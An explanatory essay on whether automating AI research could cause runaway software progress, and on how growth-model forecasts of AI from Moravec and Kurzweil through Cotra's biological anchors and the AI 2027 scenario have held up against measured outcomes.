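This is the hyperbolic equation with b = λ + φ − 1. Progress runs away if λ + φ is above 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same condition as r being above 1. If λ + φ is below 1, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows down.

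The table assumes that software efficiency takes six months to double the first time after AI takes over.

| λ + φ | Second doubling | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 10 years | 50 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 6.4 months | 7.0 years | 21 years | Never |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 5.0 years | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 5.6 months | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 7.5 years |
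| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 3.9 years |

A change from 0.9 to 1.1 turns a fade into an explosion, but the difference is hard to see at first. The second doubling differs by less than a month between the two cases, and nobody measures AI progress that precisely. Even a thousandfold gain takes only about twice as long at 0.9 as at 1.1. Software efficiency must also have some upper limit, so a real explosion would level off, and a slow explosion might reach that limit only a little sooner than a slow fade would.

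Estimates of r for software lie close to the threshold. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record its progress in detail, and values above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide error ranges. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call this evidence imperfect and mixed. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a central value of 1.2 for AI in 2025, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range is so wide that the probabilities they give are mostly a matter of judgment. They estimated a chance of about 60% that AI software would make more than three years' worth of progress in under a year once AI had automated the research, and about 20% that it would make more than ten years' worth.

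### Would computing power hold it back?

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and software improvements don't create more chips. Whether this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce computing power with more researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or learn from smaller ones. When σ is below 1, scarce computing power limits progress no matter how many researchers the company adds.

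Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and a company then gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more computing power for experiments. Its effective research effort rises about 270-fold if σ is 2, but only doubles if σ is 0.5. In the second case, adding millions more researchers would make almost no further difference.

Whitfill and Wu show that runaway progress requires λ + φ to exceed 1 if σ is above 1, and φ alone to exceed 1 if σ is below 1. The second condition is implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then already be enough to produce runaway progress.

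Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power seemed easy to substitute for each other. But the companies' largest models had also grown, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

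The same data set therefore supports both an explosion and a hard bottleneck. It has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. An error in that ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio over time could distort both results.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* sets this bottleneck aside and focuses on human labour. Research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and people still have to do some of them. In the model, better technology gives a company more AI labour for the same computing power and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stays the same, those tasks soon limit what extra AI labour can achieve, so runaway progress depends heavily on how quickly the share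 shrinks.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that the usual equation wrongly implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, let more researchers work usefully at once.

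If those tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual prediction holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower. If they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely, so an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Nobody knows the answer yet, and it can't be worked out from the older estimates of r.

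### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop from published data. It is the product of three quantities: the returns to research, r; the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI; and the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power.

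They assume that AI companies' software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled every year, so r is 1. They measure capability with Epoch's index, the ECI, on which a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must increase research effort 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

Almost no direct evidence shows how much each point contributes. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers, but Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, less than the 15% required. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineers'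 work is only part of research.

That calculation gives a loop strength of 0.56, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The paper lists estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year, and a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The next table repeats the calculation with these alternatives.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Loop strength if AI doubles productivity | Loop strength if AI quadruples productivity |
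|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The most favourable combination crosses the threshold, but it probably overstates r, since research inputs may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Including that growth in research inputs would lower r.

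The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would have averaged 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their conclusion that the loop is too weak is reasonable for the period they examined but is weak evidence about 2027.

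A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If research inputs from outside the loop keep growing steadily, feedback of strength x eventually multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 1/(1 − x). At 0.5 the rate doubles, and at 0.9 it is ten times as high. METR's October 2026 assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is compatible with a loop that would fade without more chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* also distinguishes acceleration from crossing the threshold, and adds that a loop can cross it before any acceleration is visible. Companies that share their improvements could cross the threshold together even if none would alone.

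Crossing the threshold may bring only a temporary spurt. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code already using a chip at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. If AI keeps improving fastest at tasks that a computer can check, software efficiency could also accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

Other feedback could make up for a weak software loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and it may help people design better chips. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops outside software may take five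 to 20 years instead of a few months. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of AI, think that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

Better data could narrow the range. AI companies know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, but they have published very little of this data. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest randomized trials that measure how much more research people get done with a more capable model. Repeating such a trial with each new model would show whether the contribution per ECI point is approaching 15%. That would be more useful for a forecast than fitting another curve to benchmark scores.

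## How have model-based forecasts of AI turned out?

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have used growth models to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, but the forecasts rest on assumptions about computing power, algorithms or test scores, and enough time has passed to check many of those assumptions.

### Matching the brain's computing power

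Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reasoned that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computing power as a brain. He started from the retina, because engineers knew how to imitate its detection of edges and motion. In his 1998 estimate, matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so it would need 10¹⁴. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he had used a lower figure, 10¹³, and predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010 and personal computers by 2030.

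Moravec's curve predicted computing power well, though the hardware arrived earlier than he forecast. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ calculations per second in 2002, and by 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do 8 × 10¹³. But he was wrong to assume that ability would soon follow. Nobody had human-level AI in 2010, because nobody knew how to program or train it.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He forecast that a $1,000 computer would match it by 2019, and that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a computer from a person. The price forecast was far too optimistic. A 2022 graphics card falls short of the forecast speed per $1,000 by a factor of roughly 50 to 400, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

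Kurzweil's Turing test date may still prove right. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. If he wins, his date will have been right even though his estimate of how much computing power $1,000 would buy was badly wrong, because developers trained their models on enormous clusters of chips instead of waiting for cheap computers.

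### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared AI with biology much more carefully in a 2020 draft report. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, by estimating when someone will be able to afford the computation to train it. That date depends on how much computation the training would take with 2020's algorithms, how fast algorithms improve, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much developers will spend.

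Cotra used six "anchors" for the amount of computation. The lowest is the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), that is 10²⁴ operations before any adjustments. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is the computation performed by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. Of the other four, one uses the size of the human genome, and three use scaling laws to estimate how much data a brain-sized neural network would need. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability distribution with a median of about 2050.

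Cotra seems to have assumed much too slow a rate of algorithmic progress. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halves about every eight months for language models, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed fourfold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 180-fold. The newer estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it may not apply equally to the abilities Cotra had in mind.

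In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that developers might be able to train it on fairly short tasks. These were changes in her judgement about the goal and the anchors, and because the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, such judgements largely determine the date. Neither her original median date nor the revised one has arrived, but by November 2026 she was far more alarmed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

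### The AI 2027 model and its shrinking doublings

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent later that year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, when writing began. Others on the project expected slower progress. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

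One of the project's forecasting methods extended METR's time horizon to the level a superhuman coder would need. In one version, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In another, to which the forecasters gave a little under half of the probability, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T.

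If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. This is a hyperbolic curve, like von Foerster's for population.

| Months after the start | Growth if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time |
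|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 | 40-fold | 150-fold |
| 36 | 256-fold | 40,000-fold |
| 45 | 1,024-fold | Infinite |

The two versions are hard to tell apart in the first year, and the starting horizon has little effect on the second version. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the curve reaches a month of full-time work (167 hours) after 28 months. If it starts a thousand times shorter, at less than a second, the curve takes 39 months. With a constant doubling time, the same change would add a delay of almost four years.

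The end date depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the forecasters chose themselves. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, in late 2032. At 15%, it would do so after 30 months, in late 2027.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The physicist objected that *AI 2027* neither derived its accelerating curve from a theory nor estimated it from data, and that the curve fit METR's past measurements poorly.

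The curve can be checked by running it backwards. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of almost six seconds in 2019, compared with METR's figure of about two, which is a fairly small error over six years. But if each doubling is instead 5% shorter than the last, the result is about one second, which is roughly as close, so the old data aren't enough to determine which end date is right. The full simulation also included AI speeding up its own development, which bends the curve further away from the early measurements.

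The forecasters acknowledged errors and corrected the model, but defended its assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, would come faster than the last. They argued that an AI system able to do a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project, so later doublings should be easier. They also argued that if AI eventually does every task people can do, however long, its horizon has to become infinite at some point.

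Cotra makes a similar argument. People usually divide year-long software projects into pieces of a few weeks, and AI managers could perhaps assign such pieces to AI workers, so AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Her argument is a good reason to expect shorter doublings eventually, but it doesn't show that they should have started shrinking in 2025, or that each should take 10% less time than the last. Someone who doubted that AI was about to take off had little reason to change their mind because of the model.

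In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the original model with its *AI Futures Model*, which forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the original had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Journalists misunderstood the revision, and in January 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to explain how their views had changed.

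### How AI 2027 scored

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. A score of 100% means a quantity advanced as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
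| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A central curve from the model | 104% of the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon | The graph shared with the scenario | 66% of the predicted pace |

The two time-horizon scores differ because the graph contained an error and showed faster growth than the model predicted. The forecast's clearest miss was on the benchmark, which stood at 72% at the time of the forecast and gained 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

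Overall, the authors estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged over categories, such as revenue and computing power, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power and they didn't want that subject to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. The authors also judged that most of the events the scenario described were on schedule.

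In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. It had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher grade alone doesn't show that the scenario had become more accurate. The scenario's account of mid-2026 did poorly. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but as far as AI Futures Project knew, this hadn't happened.

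METR's long-run trend would have predicted time horizons less accurately than the AI 2027 model. Claude 3.7's revised horizon was an hour. If horizons doubled every seven months, as in METR's trend, they would reach three hours by February 2026. The AI 2027 model's doubling time of 4.5 months gives about six hours, or about seven if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, though it was imprecise. This comparison can't show whether doubling times are getting shorter.

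Naam instead judges the scenario by real work and finds a much larger error. He calculates that its original curve overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The scenario's authors expected a gap between benchmarks and real work, but a smaller one. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only a factor of two or three.

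### A sudden change in November 2026

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that anyone could know which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore gave the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part due to AI, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The part due to AI then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so the model predicts full coding automation in May 2028.

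The forecast date is sensitive to how much AI already raises productivity. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a gain as low as a factor of 1.04, which would push the date back to 2030, although METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

The full model's three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. They combined the model with their own judgement to make their final forecasts for an Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI.

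| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. If METR is right, their revised model predicted too little help from AI before full automation.

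All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

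Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later. This procedure relies on the few simulations that matched an outcome that was very unlikely under the model. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, those simulations may have matched METR's estimate for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

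The new forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain and hard for outsiders to check. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months before they did, since AI companies were already describing rapid internal progress.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Cotra misjudged progress in 2026 as well. On 14 January, her median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her forecast slightly because progress might have sped up.

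Three weeks after Cotra made her forecast, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was already about half her median. The model solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

A simple trend could have been more accurate, depending on where it started. These forecasts extend Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's original tasks from the model's release in November 2025 to the end of 2026.

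| Systems included in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

The most recent trend gives a figure well above 40 hours, which Cotra thought had only a 20% chance of being exceeded. In January that trend had the shortest record and was the least certain, so it was harder to pick then than it is in hindsight. Because of METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours, there may never be a precise result to compare with her forecast.

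Other specialists also underestimated AI progress. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a Redwood post, Greenblatt acknowledges that he also underestimated AI systems' time horizons on large software tasks that are easy to check. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates they are around 20 times as long.

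In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions, about many future risks. The experts' median forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, the experts had assigned an average probability of about 25% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters about 10%.

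Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, however. Participants in one survey predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. The same participants underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, and the overshoot probably isn't a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much.

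### Why it is hard to score these forecasts

The main forecasts can't be checked yet. Cotra's dates for transformative AI are 2040 and 2050, and AI 2027's most important predictions are for the coming year. The results so far aren't independent, because a single strong AI model can raise benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue at once. Fifteen predictions about 2025 therefore provide less evidence than fifteen predictions about unrelated events.

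The milestones have also changed. The AI Futures Project first forecast a superhuman coder, then the slightly less demanding Automated Coder, and in November focused on a Superhuman AI Researcher. Since August its forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically possible. This assumption makes sense for a model that can't predict government decisions. But if governments or companies slow development and the milestone isn't reached in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

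Forecasters often grade themselves, because few other people have the time or interest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, calls Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The AI Futures Project publishes its grading calculations, so readers can check how each choice affects the grade. Grades can also depend heavily on who assigns them. Kurzweil rated 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for that year, they rated fewer than half as true or weakly true.
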